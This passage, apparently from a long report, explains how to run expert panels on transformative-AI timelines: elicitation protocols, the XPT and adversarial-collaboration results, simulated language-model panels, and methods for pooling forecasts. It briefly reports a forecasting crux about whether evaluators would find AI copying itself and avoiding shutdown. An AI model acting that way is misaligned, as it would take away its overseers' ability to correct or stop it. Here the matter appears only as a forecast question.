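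For dates, facilitators can use a different technique, the bisection method, in which experts name years instead of probabilities. It is part of the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a set of tools by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. Suppose a researcher thinks transformative AI could arrive at any time between 2028 and 2150. The facilitator asks for a year such that she would as happily bet on an earlier date as on a later one. She says 2045, which is her median. She then divides the earlier period in the same way, at 2037, and the later one at 2065. Each of the four periods should now seem equally likely to her, and if one doesn't, she adjusts the years. Her answers imply a probability of just under 25 percent by the start of 2037.

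The technique is easy to get wrong. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the British defence laboratory Dstl, suggests getting the median by asking for the most likely value, so as not to confuse the expert. But in a lopsided distribution, the most likely value is not the median. The researcher might consider 2038 the single most likely year but still think the chances are better than even that she'll have to wait longer. If a facilitator recorded 2038 as her median, her whole timeline would shift seven years earlier. The guide also reports that people judge medians fairly well but struggle with extreme percentiles, so it makes sense to ask for quartiles rather than the 1-in-100 case.

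Hard questions are often easier to answer in parts. Morgan split the airport trip into walking to the car, driving, and getting from the car to the gate. When one part depends on another, the expert has to judge it for given values of the other. O'Hagan's *SHELF* provides a template for this called the extension method. An AI researcher might first estimate how much computing power developers will have in 2036, then say what AI could do with a small, medium or large amount. As with the 2016 list of open problems, multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps gives too low a probability for the outcome if there are other ways to reach it.

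Most guides also recommend training. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, distinguish between knowing a subject, applying that knowledge to new circumstances, and expressing the knowledge and its limits in numbers. Practice questions about the weather or sport can help with the last of these, because the answers arrive quickly and nobody gets drawn into a technical argument. Practice on the actual subject may engage experts more. Hanea and colleagues suggest using both, but found no formal study showing that training and feedback work in these protocols, apart from some research on undergraduates.

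### Four protocols

A protocol combines steps like these into a fixed procedure. The four best-known protocols differ mainly in how much experts learn about each other's answers.

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser both wanted a Delphi exercise for AI. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer questions separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then answer again, sometimes several times. The anonymity is meant to stop experts from deferring to a famous colleague or sticking to a position out of pride. But if the summary contains only numbers, an expert who has misread a question will see that her answer is unusual without learning why. Organisers can reduce this problem by also sharing the experts' reasons.

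In a SHELF workshop, the experts write down private judgements, see everyone's answers and discuss them. The facilitator then asks the group to agree on a single set of probabilities. O'Hagan (2023), in *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, explains that these should be the beliefs of a "rational impartial observer", an imaginary person who has no stake and has followed the whole discussion. If one expert says 5 percent and another says 40, they might agree that this observer would say 15 percent after weighing their arguments, even if neither changes their own view.

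Asking the group to agree on what a fair listener would believe is meant to prevent both stalemate and haggling. It resembles the earthquake panels' agreement about what the wider community would believe, but the experts don't have to guess what absent colleagues think. However, a confident speaker may persuade the group that any fair listener would side with him. The blog Healthcare Economist reports O'Hagan's advice to choose four to eight experts who don't naturally defer to others but will take their opinions into account. Because the final judgement belongs to the group, nobody can see afterwards which members changed their minds. In later descriptions of SHELF, the facilitator uses an average if the group can't agree.

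Australian researchers developed the IDEA protocol (short for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate") for biosecurity and tested it in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the steps. Experts investigate the question, consulting anyone they like except each other, and answer it privately. A facilitator then shows them all the answers under codenames and leads a discussion, after which they privately answer again. An analyst averages the second answers. Because the experts don't have to agree, they can use the discussion to share evidence and find misunderstandings instead of negotiating.

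One example shows how a misunderstanding can distort a group's average. A group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one person gave 0.5 or less, but that person's answer raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates, including the outlier, and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

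When the answer is a quantity, IDEA adds a fourth step, in which the expert says how sure she is that her range contains the true value. Suppose she predicts that in two years AI agents will complete tasks that take a skilled person 200 hours, with a range of 100 to 400, and is 60 percent sure of that range. To compare her with colleagues, the analyst rescales everyone's range to 80 percent confidence. For hers, he multiplies the distance from her best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives about 67 to 467 hours. In one experiment that Hemming and colleagues cite, people were less overconfident when they chose their own level of confidence than when they had to give a range at a set level, such as 80 percent.

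In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts answer without discussion or feedback from colleagues, and they never revise their answers. Mixed in with the real questions are test questions from the same field, to which the analysts know the answers or soon will. The analysts give more weight to experts whose ranges on the test questions tend to contain the truth without being uselessly wide. The aim is to weight experts by their judgement rather than their reputation. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), the method informed decisions throughout the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, and also in public health and aviation safety.

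Good test questions are hard to write. Hanea and colleagues say that they should have exactly the same format as the main questions and require the same kind of thinking, because nobody has shown that skill on one type of task carries over to another. *Forecasting Transformative AI* included four test questions, such as whether self-driving cars would reach a given level by the end of 2019 and whether AI would beat a professional team at the video game *Dota 2*. These asked for the probability of a single event within about three years, whereas the main questions asked for dates that might be fifty years away. The answers could show that someone was poor at forecasting near-term AI events, but not much about how well she could forecast such distant dates.

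Hanea and colleagues note that no well-powered experiment has compared the established protocols. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared two of them, but with only three experts on one clinical trial. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the individual steps and found empirical evidence for almost none of the available choices. An organiser therefore has to choose methods mostly according to which mistakes her panel is likely to make.

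### Two days on transformative AI by 2036

Suppose a foundation wants to repeat the 2016 exercise with six machine learning researchers and two days of their time. The researchers will probably use words differently from one another, have heard many famous people's forecasts, and know each other. The IDEA protocol, with a few elements borrowed from other protocols, suits such a group best.

The organisers ask whether, by 31 December 2036, AI will meet at least one of the three descriptions in Karnofsky's more detailed definition. They keep his definition so that their result can be compared with his, but add rules to close gaps that caused trouble elsewhere. Robots count, and a system has to be able to do the work, whether or not anyone uses it. Forecasts must allow for war, regulation and economic collapse, because the foundation wants to know what will actually happen. In 2037, three named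 judges will decide whether AI met the definition by the deadline, testing systems on tasks drawn at random from O*NET. O*NET lists American occupations, which imperfectly represent the world's, but no comparable list covers the world. Two outside experts check the wording of the question before anyone answers.

There are three sub-questions:

1. Will AI be able to do, unaided and at any cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages?
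2. If so, will it be able to do them for about what it costs to employ people?
3. If AI doesn't meet this description, will it meet either of the others, by doing all of scientists' work on a technology that transforms the world or by being at the centre of one, such as autonomous weapons?

The third sub-question ensures that the calculation accounts for other routes. It will also be the hardest to judge in 2037, because it concerns systems' effects on the world as well as their capabilities. Six machine learning researchers probably have the most predictive expertise on the first sub-question and the least on the third, so the foundation should see the answer to each sub-question separately.

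Each researcher receives about twenty pages of evidence two weeks beforehand. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* makes reviewing the evidence a required step in every method, but Hemming and colleagues prefer to hold back background material until after the first round, in case experts anchor on it. A reasonable compromise is to send measurements and hold back predictions. The pack covers what AI agents can do and at what cost, how fast both are changing, where current systems fail, and the best short case for and against rapid progress, but it includes no one's predicted dates or probabilities.

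The first morning begins with training and two practice questions. The group then discusses borderline cases, such as a system that can do an accountant's work but needs a person to check it once a week, without mentioning probabilities. In the afternoon, the facilitator and a junior researcher who knows the literature interview each member alone for half an hour. They ask for the member's lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability for each sub-question, then for an overall probability and the year by which the member thinks it reaches 50%. Meanwhile, the others answer eight test questions about AI results that the organisers know but haven't published. Eight answers are only enough to reveal gross overconfidence, but that is still useful to know. This makes 15 questions in total, and Hemming and colleagues allow 15 to 20 in one day.

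Here is how one member, codenamed Heron, might answer, in percent.

| | Lowest | Highest | Best, day one | Best, day two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able to do the work at any cost | 10 | 60 | 30 | 25 |
| If so, at about human cost | 40 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Otherwise, meets another description | 2 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Overall, calculated from the parts | | | 26 | 22 |
| Overall, asked directly | 5 | 40 | 15 | 22 |

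On day one, the expert's estimates give an 18 percent chance (30 percent of 60 percent) that AI meets the description about jobs. In the remaining 82 percent of cases, she sees a 10 percent chance of reaching transformative AI by another route, which adds about 8 points and brings the total to 26 percent. But when asked directly for the total, she said 15 percent. The interviewer shows her both figures without telling her which to prefer. Perhaps she forgot the other routes when she answered directly, or said 10 percent for them because it sounded modest. She leaves the difference unresolved overnight. She also gave 2035 as the year by which the chance reaches 50 percent, which fits neither figure, and she immediately changes it to 2043.

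That evening the analyst plots everyone's answers under codenames. The six members know each other's opinions and may be able to guess who gave which answer, but the codenames spare them from announcing a number in front of the group. They spend the second morning discussing the answers, starting with the sub-question on which they differ most. The facilitator asks what would have to be true for the highest answer to be right, then the lowest, and nobody may dismiss an argument before restating it to the satisfaction of whoever made it. Suppose one member had given 70 percent on the first sub-question because she was thinking only of work done at a computer. She can correct that in a minute, and the group can spend the rest of the hour on a real disagreement, such as whether robots will learn manual trades by 2036. The organisers hand out published forecasts only after this discussion.

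In the afternoon, all six members answer again in private. Heron lowers her answer on ability because she had underrated how much paid work is physical, and raises her answer on cost because a colleague showed her how quickly prices were falling. She now thinks the other routes are less likely, and trusts the calculation more than her first impression. The organisers also ask each member how likely the three judges are to say that AI met the definition. They keep this answer separate from the member's beliefs about AI, and can score it in 2037.

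The foundation publishes all six members' answers from both days, with their reasons, so readers can see if, for example, two members say 40 percent and four say 2 percent.

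## Does discussion improve experts' forecasts?

Heron, the imaginary panel member, changed all three of her component estimates after a morning's discussion with five colleagues. Her reasons sounded good, but people usually have reasons even when a discussion leads them to a mistake. An organiser would want to know whether estimates tend to be more accurate after discussion before taking up two days of six researchers' time.

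### What experts gain and lose by talking

The best argument for discussion is that experts know different things. Suppose six researchers all start from a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, and each has seen one unpublished result that ought to double the odds. Each of them says 18 percent, so their average is also 18 percent. But if the six results are independent, someone who knew about all of them should say 88 percent. To reach that figure, the researchers would have to tell each other what they have seen, because averaging their answers doesn't combine their evidence.

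Now suppose all six have seen the same result. Then 18 percent is right, and hearing five colleagues mention that result is no reason to go higher, though in conversation it's easy to mistake repetition for confirmation. Conversation also favours facts everyone already knows. If each person has a one in five chance of mentioning any given fact she knows, a fact that all six know comes up 74 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a fact that only one of them knows.

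Discussion also exposes misreadings, like the starfish estimate that distorted one group's average, and reveals when people are using a word such as "automation" in different senses. These benefits don't require anyone to have private knowledge.

The main drawback of discussion is that it can make experts' errors less independent. If 30 percent of the variance in their errors is shared, averaging five experts' answers cuts the typical error to 66 percent of one person's. If discussion makes them think more alike and the shared part rises to 60 percent, averaging cuts it only to 82 percent. Discussion would then have to reduce each expert's typical error by about a fifth for the average to be as accurate as it was without discussion. The answers would also lie closer together, which a reader could easily mistake for greater accuracy.

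### Junior and senior researchers in one room

If four early-career researchers on a panel privately forecast 30 percent and two professors forecast 5 percent, the average is about 22 percent. If a professor speaks first and the four early-career researchers move halfway towards his forecast, the average drops to about 13 percent.

Younger panelists who move their forecasts toward a professor's may be right to do so, since he may have watched two similar methods stall and be able to explain why. But they may also move because he reviews their papers or could hire them, and the change in their forecasts would look the same in either case. In AI, the younger members are often the ones who ran the latest experiments, so deference could lead the panel to overlook its newest evidence. Rank doesn't always go with age, and an engineer who hints at her company's unreleased results might sway a panel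 of professors.

Collecting answers privately before and after the discussion helps, because nobody has to contradict a professor aloud. The facilitator can also ask the most junior members to present their evidence first, and ask anyone whose forecast changes by more than a few points to write down the argument that changed it. If the only reason given is that the professor seemed sure, readers can discount the change. This advice rests mostly on common sense, and Hanea and colleagues know of no study of how facilitators influence group dynamics in these protocols.

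### Experiments on structured discussion

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Gene Rowe and George Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments on Delphi groups, which exchange answers without meeting. These groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in 2, with 2 ties. They were more accurate than groups that met for ordinary discussion in 5 studies and less accurate in 1, with 2 ties. Many of the participants were students answering factual questions, so the results are better evidence about the procedure than about experts.

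Hemming and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol by randomly dividing 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef into eight groups and asking them to predict 14 outcomes there. Discussion helped clear up ambiguous wording, and the answers given after it were better than the first ones, for both individuals and groups. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) cites two further studies in which discussion improved experts' calibration even though everyone had the same background material. If this holds generally, sharing information is not the only way discussion improves forecasts.

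The Good Judgment Project worked on a larger scale, in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. It randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone without training and gave others training, teammates or both. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the project's best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of the untrained people working alone by 60 percent. Only part of that margin can come from discussion, since the method also drew on training and a better formula. But the project's researchers found that teamwork, training and grouping top performers into elite teams each improved accuracy.

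All these questions had answers the researchers could look up or wait for. Most other research on forecasters' judgement is similarly limited because it covers geopolitical events up to two years away. Forecasters who learn every few months how they did have a reason to listen to a teammate with a better record, but nobody has such a record on transformative AI.

### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) extended the questions to 2100. From June to October 2022, its 169 superforecasters and experts estimated risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. They first forecast alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The two groups exchanged views only in the later stages. In *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked recruits for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks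 and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments and accuracy on near-term questions. For questions about the distant future, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. This gives people a reason to understand their opponents, although someone can predict an opponent's forecast perfectly without being persuaded by it.

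The experts and superforecasters ended far apart on AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

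The groups also differed on timing, though less sharply. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but both dates were too late. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters gave this a 1 percent probability and experts gave it 9 percent.

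Several participants thought the discussion had been too limited to change minds. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, complained that the organisers had spread the persuasion over 59 questions instead of concentrating on a few central disagreements. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. Damien Laird doubted that comment threads suited such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls. Another participant recalled that his team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

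In *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten post that quotes McCluskey, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before the tournament. He thought even a smart person couldn't absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions.

Karger and colleagues instead think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because those forecasts would not soon be checked. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. That pattern could also arise without bias, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

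Their other evidence is harder to dismiss. The same people overestimated how worried everyone else was about AI in the long run. This suggests that when panels ask members to estimate their colleagues' views, as earthquake panels do, members may partly report their own.

### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer participants and more help. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Participants focused mainly on risk rather than timelines, and had to say whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

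Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given human extinction from AI less than a 1 percent chance in the XPT. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and other people with knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent. The organisers began recruiting this concerned group by asking for recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. They deliberately chose people from the two ends of the range of opinion, so the results don't show how opinion is distributed in the field.

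Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's position. Moderators led about 35 of these hour-long calls. Most sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours, much of that time on an online forum.

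| Median chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

Even this small change had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the increased response to AI from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six mentioned something like a new argument, about how often other species died out after humans arrived. The project had no comparison group that followed the news but skipped the calls, so nobody knows exactly how much the calls contributed.

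Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups simply hadn't understood each other. In a survey at the end, each group could list the other's main arguments well, though this doesn't quite show that they saw why the other side found those arguments convincing. The sceptics' lists omitted one of the concerned group's own points, that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right. Three concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people on both sides still felt misunderstood.

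### Looking for evidence that would settle it

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds about 2100, with most answers due by 2030. The organisers turned 33 of these into quick forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the event happened.

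One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, though people often argue about them.

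Arithmetic partly explains small numbers like these. A consistent forecaster can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction, so her possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her present one. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1 percent can therefore see at most a 10 percent chance of it ever reaching 1 percent. Her estimate could still change a lot if something she considers very unlikely happened. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for such events separately and called them "red flags".

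Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic said 2450, and the median concerned participant said 2045. Some sceptics expected that a long tail of tasks would still need people, or thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

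The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. They put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low well-being, at 30 percent (the sceptics) and 40 percent (the concerned group).

The agreement about 2100 is only limited evidence that a panel on transformative AI would agree about earlier dates, because two people can both give 90 percent by 2100 while one gives 5 percent by 2036 and the other gives 50. The deadlock over catastrophe also doesn't mean that a panel on timelines would reach a deadlock. Its members would have fewer questions to settle, since they could leave aside what goals AI systems might have and whether governments could stop them. They would also have more measurements to discuss, such as how long a task AI agents can finish on their own.

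### Why people who understand each other still disagree

Two forecasters may fail to converge because they have different evidence. Discussion should reduce this kind of disagreement, unless secrecy prevents them from sharing what they know. Different evidence probably explains little of the gap in the 2023 project, where people spent weeks exchanging arguments and could repeat each other's.

They may also have started from different priors, meaning the probabilities they held before considering the evidence. Suppose they agree that a new finding multiplies the odds of some event by ten. A forecaster who started at 0.1 percent should now say about 1 percent, and one who started at 20 percent should say about 71 percent. The gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70, even though both responded to the finding in the same way. So a wider gap doesn't show that anyone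 ignored the evidence.

The 2023 participants seemed to have different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones, as it was for large mammals on most continents. More evidence about AI won't quickly settle which starting point is right.

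Lastly, forecasters can give different weights to the same argument. The concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future. Small differences in confidence about each step can produce a large difference in confidence about the conclusion. If a conclusion depends on six steps, a forecaster who gives each step an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, would give the conclusion a 26 percent chance, while one who gives each step 50 percent would give it less than 2 percent.

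One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* objected that nobody had shown this to be a general difference in outlook. If the concerned group trusts long arguments only when they are about AI, it may be making an exception for an idea it is attached to. The objection seems fair, and researchers could test it. The institute suggests checking whether the difference appears in other debates, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse.

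Conditional questions help an organiser tell these cases apart. Suppose two members disagree about transformative AI by 2036, but both would say 60 percent if agents could complete month-long projects by 2029. Then they mostly disagree about what agents will be able to do in 2029, and can compare evidence on that. If one would say 60 percent and the other 10 percent, they disagree about what such an ability would imply for transformative AI. A survey after the XPT asked respondents to assume AGI by 2070. The median superforecaster then put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent and the median AI expert put it at 6 percent, so different timelines can't account for most of that disagreement.

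Experts may also keep their views for reasons that have little to do with evidence. For both groups in the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a sensible one, that when people you trust change their minds, it suggests they have learned something. But if everyone waits for their peers to change first, a group can hold a view longer than its members' evidence justifies.

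Discussion can be useful even when it doesn't bring forecasters closer to agreement. The 2023 results show funders that the two sides mostly agree about how capable AI will become this century but disagree about what happens next, a distinction that the average forecasts alone would not have shown.

### Panels of language models

Researchers can put the same language models through a panel twice, once with discussion and once without, which they can't do with human experts because the experts would remember the first time. Schneider and Schramm gave groups of three models 202 forecasting questions from a 2025 tournament, all since resolved. The models answered separately, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and answered again.

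Groups of three different models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, all since superseded) improved slightly. When all three had the same information, their log loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481, about 4 percent. Log loss is a penalty that grows as a forecaster gives less probability to what happens. The drop is roughly equivalent to raising the typical probability they gave to the true outcome from 61 to 62 percent. Groups of three copies of one model didn't improve. Schneider and Schramm speculate that copies share the same biases, so a copy's forecast offers no outside perspective.

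That fits the argument for choosing panel members who think differently, but only weakly supports it. The gain was small, and only one of the four set-ups produced a statistically significant change. The experiment also couldn't test whether discussion helps by pooling knowledge, because the extra information Schneider and Schramm supplied didn't improve even the first forecasts.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, had models play every part in a Delphi exercise. Five instances of a model each played a different expert, such as a particular kind of security specialist, and another instance summarised their answers between rounds. A human Delphi exercise with three rounds typically takes three or four months.

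To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz hid an AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tests and asked the panel to estimate it from other agents' results. Panels using the two leading models were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other agents' scores. But these panels answered in a single round, so the result shows that the models could estimate well but not whether discussion helped them. Estimating one missing score among twenty is also much easier than predicting when something unprecedented will happen.

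Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to repeat three studies of human experts, on malware, ransomware and melting ice sheets. The models' estimates were close to the humans' on most quantities. They differed most on forecasts far into the future and on open-ended counts, where every panel was least certain. Forecasting a date for transformative AI would involve the same difficulty. Even close agreement would be weak confirmation, since the models learned from text that human experts wrote. A model trained on hundreds of published AI timelines may repeat their median without adding any evidence.

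Simulated panels also lack much of what makes human discussion risky or valuable. A model playing a doctoral student doesn't need a reference from the model playing her professor, and no persona has seen a rival laboratory's unpublished results or spent twenty years watching methods fail. These experiments therefore can't show whether six real researchers would defer to the most famous person in the room, or what they would learn from each other.

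Simulated panels are more useful for checking questions before the human panel meets. In the ransomware study, the models consistently answered one question differently from the experts. Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasoning and traced the difference to an ambiguity in the question. After they clarified the wording, the models gave consistent estimates. An organiser could run her draft questions through such a panel in an afternoon and fix any that the models read in two ways before the experts see them.

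## How should the forecasts of several experts be combined?

Suppose six researchers, after their discussion, privately put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 2, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 50 percent. If a funder asks for a single figure, the analyst could truthfully report 18.7, 12.5 or 12.6 percent, depending on which average she uses.

### Three averages

The mean, 18.7 percent, is the right figure for a funder who believes that one of the six experts has the correct probability but has no idea which. The two highest answers largely determine the mean, since they contribute 80 of the total 112 percentage points.

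The median, 12.5 percent, is halfway between the two middle answers. The researcher who gave the highest answer, 50 percent, could have said 99 percent without changing the median. This protects the result from a panel member who misread the question, but it also makes little use of the knowledge of a member who has good reasons for an extreme answer.

To get 12.6 percent, the analyst converts each probability to odds by dividing it by the probability that the event doesn't happen, so 50 percent becomes 1 and 2 percent becomes about 0.02. She multiplies the six odds together and takes the sixth root, which gives their geometric mean, 0.144. She then divides 0.144 by 1.144 to convert it back to a probability, 12.6 percent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result. On the logarithmic scale, evidence that doubles the odds moves every forecast the same distance, so the analyst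 is in effect averaging the experts' evidence.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that this method gives substantial weight to experts who assign an outcome a low probability. If the most sceptical researcher said 0.01 percent instead of 2 percent, the mean would barely move, from 18.7 to 18.3 percent, and the median wouldn't move at all, but the geometric mean of odds would drop from 12.6 to 5.6 percent. That drop is reasonable if she has strong evidence, but not if she typed a very small number to express general doubt.

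Taking the geometric mean of odds can also be dangerous. If one engineer gives a bridge a 50 percent chance of collapsing tonight and another gives it one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 30,000. Nobody should cross that bridge, because the first engineer may be right. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. In its example, someone hears 1 percent from one expert and 10 percent from another and doesn't know whom to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5 percent, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2 percent.

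Timelines give another reason to prefer the mean. Suppose two experts both see a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036. One gives 60 percent to the years from then until 2060 and 20 percent to later or never, while the other gives 20 percent to those years and 60 percent to later or never. The mean keeps the chance by 2036 at 20 percent, but combining their whole timelines geometrically raises it to 22 percent, only because they disagree about later decades.

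*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites studies in which averaging log odds performed very well on real forecasts, and argues that the choice of method should depend on how the forecasts will be scored. Averaging log odds matches a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes forecasters for calling an event nearly impossible if it then happens. Averaging the probabilities themselves matches squared error, the score LEAP uses.

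### When experts know different things

None of these averages can combine what each expert knows privately. In the earlier example, six researchers each had one independent result and all forecast 18 percent, so any average of their forecasts is also 18 percent. Someone who knew all six results should have said 88 percent.

Analysts of forecasting tournaments often extremize the combined forecast, which means multiplying the average log odds by a number greater than one. This pushes the forecast away from 50 percent. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), extremizing improved scores in tournament studies. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) offers a partial explanation. For a closely related kind of average, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to hurt when experts have different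 information.

For the panel that ranged from 2 to 50 percent, multiplying the average log odds by 1.5 would turn 12.6 percent into 5.2. That is a large change to make based on evidence from other subjects. Extremizing also assumes a starting point of even odds, but the researchers with the six results had started from 10 percent. Doubling their average log odds would lower their forecast from 18 percent to less than 5, when it should have risen to 88. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that the right correction, which may make the forecast less extreme, depends on what everybody knew at the start, what each expert knows privately, and what the experts all know but the decision-maker doesn't.

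A small AI panel should probably not move its average further from the prior to account for evidence the experts hold separately. There is no agreed prior for transformative AI, and experts are often overconfident, which calls for moving the average towards the prior instead. *Every pooling rule has its world* implies that if two experts have independent evidence but each overstates their log odds by a factor of two, the plain geometric mean of odds is exactly right. After two days of sharing evidence, the experts also have less private knowledge to correct for.

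### What six experts are worth

Averaging reduces error only to the extent that experts make different mistakes. Suppose each expert's error has a variance of 1 and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* experts then has an error variance of (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent experts would have a variance of 1/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

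*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With six experts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 6 divided by 3.5, or about 1.7. A hundred such experts would be equivalent to 1.98 independent ones, and no number of them could be equivalent to more than 2. Budnitz and colleagues list the model from a 1985 paper on this limit, by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, among those that people running a panel can use to check their assumptions.

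Nobody can measure the correlation between experts' errors in forecasting transformative AI, because the errors aren't known yet. But 0.5 doesn't seem extreme for six machine learning researchers who read the same papers and use the same models. At that correlation, adding a seventh similar researcher would raise the panel's worth from 1.71 to 1.75 independent experts. Adding someone equally accurate whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs, perhaps an economic historian, could raise it to 2.71, but only if the analyst gave her 37 percent of the weight. If all seven counted equally, the panel would be worth only 2.2.

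### When everyone should count equally

The historian's case shows why equal weights need a justification. Budnitz and colleagues require that the experts be either completely independent or about equally dependent on each other, and that they be equally informed and credible. The historian would violate the first condition even if she were as informed and credible as the other experts.

Experts with similar training are never independent, so the earthquake panels aim to make them equally dependent by having everyone work with the same data, models and arguments. The drawback is that their errors become more correlated.

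Budnitz and colleagues believe that facilitators can usually meet the conditions through enough structured interaction. If they can't, facilitators may use unequal weights, as with the expert who was certain of an extreme earthquake. They may also drop fixed weights and use their judgement to describe the community's spread of views, which Budnitz and colleagues call "weighing" rather than "weighting". For a panel on transformative AI, equal weights are easy to defend if the members are similar and have seen the same evidence, but harder if one member works with unreleased models.

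### Cooke's performance weights

In Roger Cooke's classical model, each expert's weight depends on her answers to test questions. Hanea and Nane (2021) set out the calculation in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. For each test question, the expert gives a value she thinks has a 5 percent chance of being too high, a value she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a value she thinks has a 5 percent chance of being too low. These three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bands, to which she has in effect given probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent.

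The calibration score compares those probabilities with the share of true answers that fell in each band. Writing *p* for the stated probability of a band, *s* for the actual share and *M* for the number of questions, the analyst calculates

2*M* × the sum over the four bands of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

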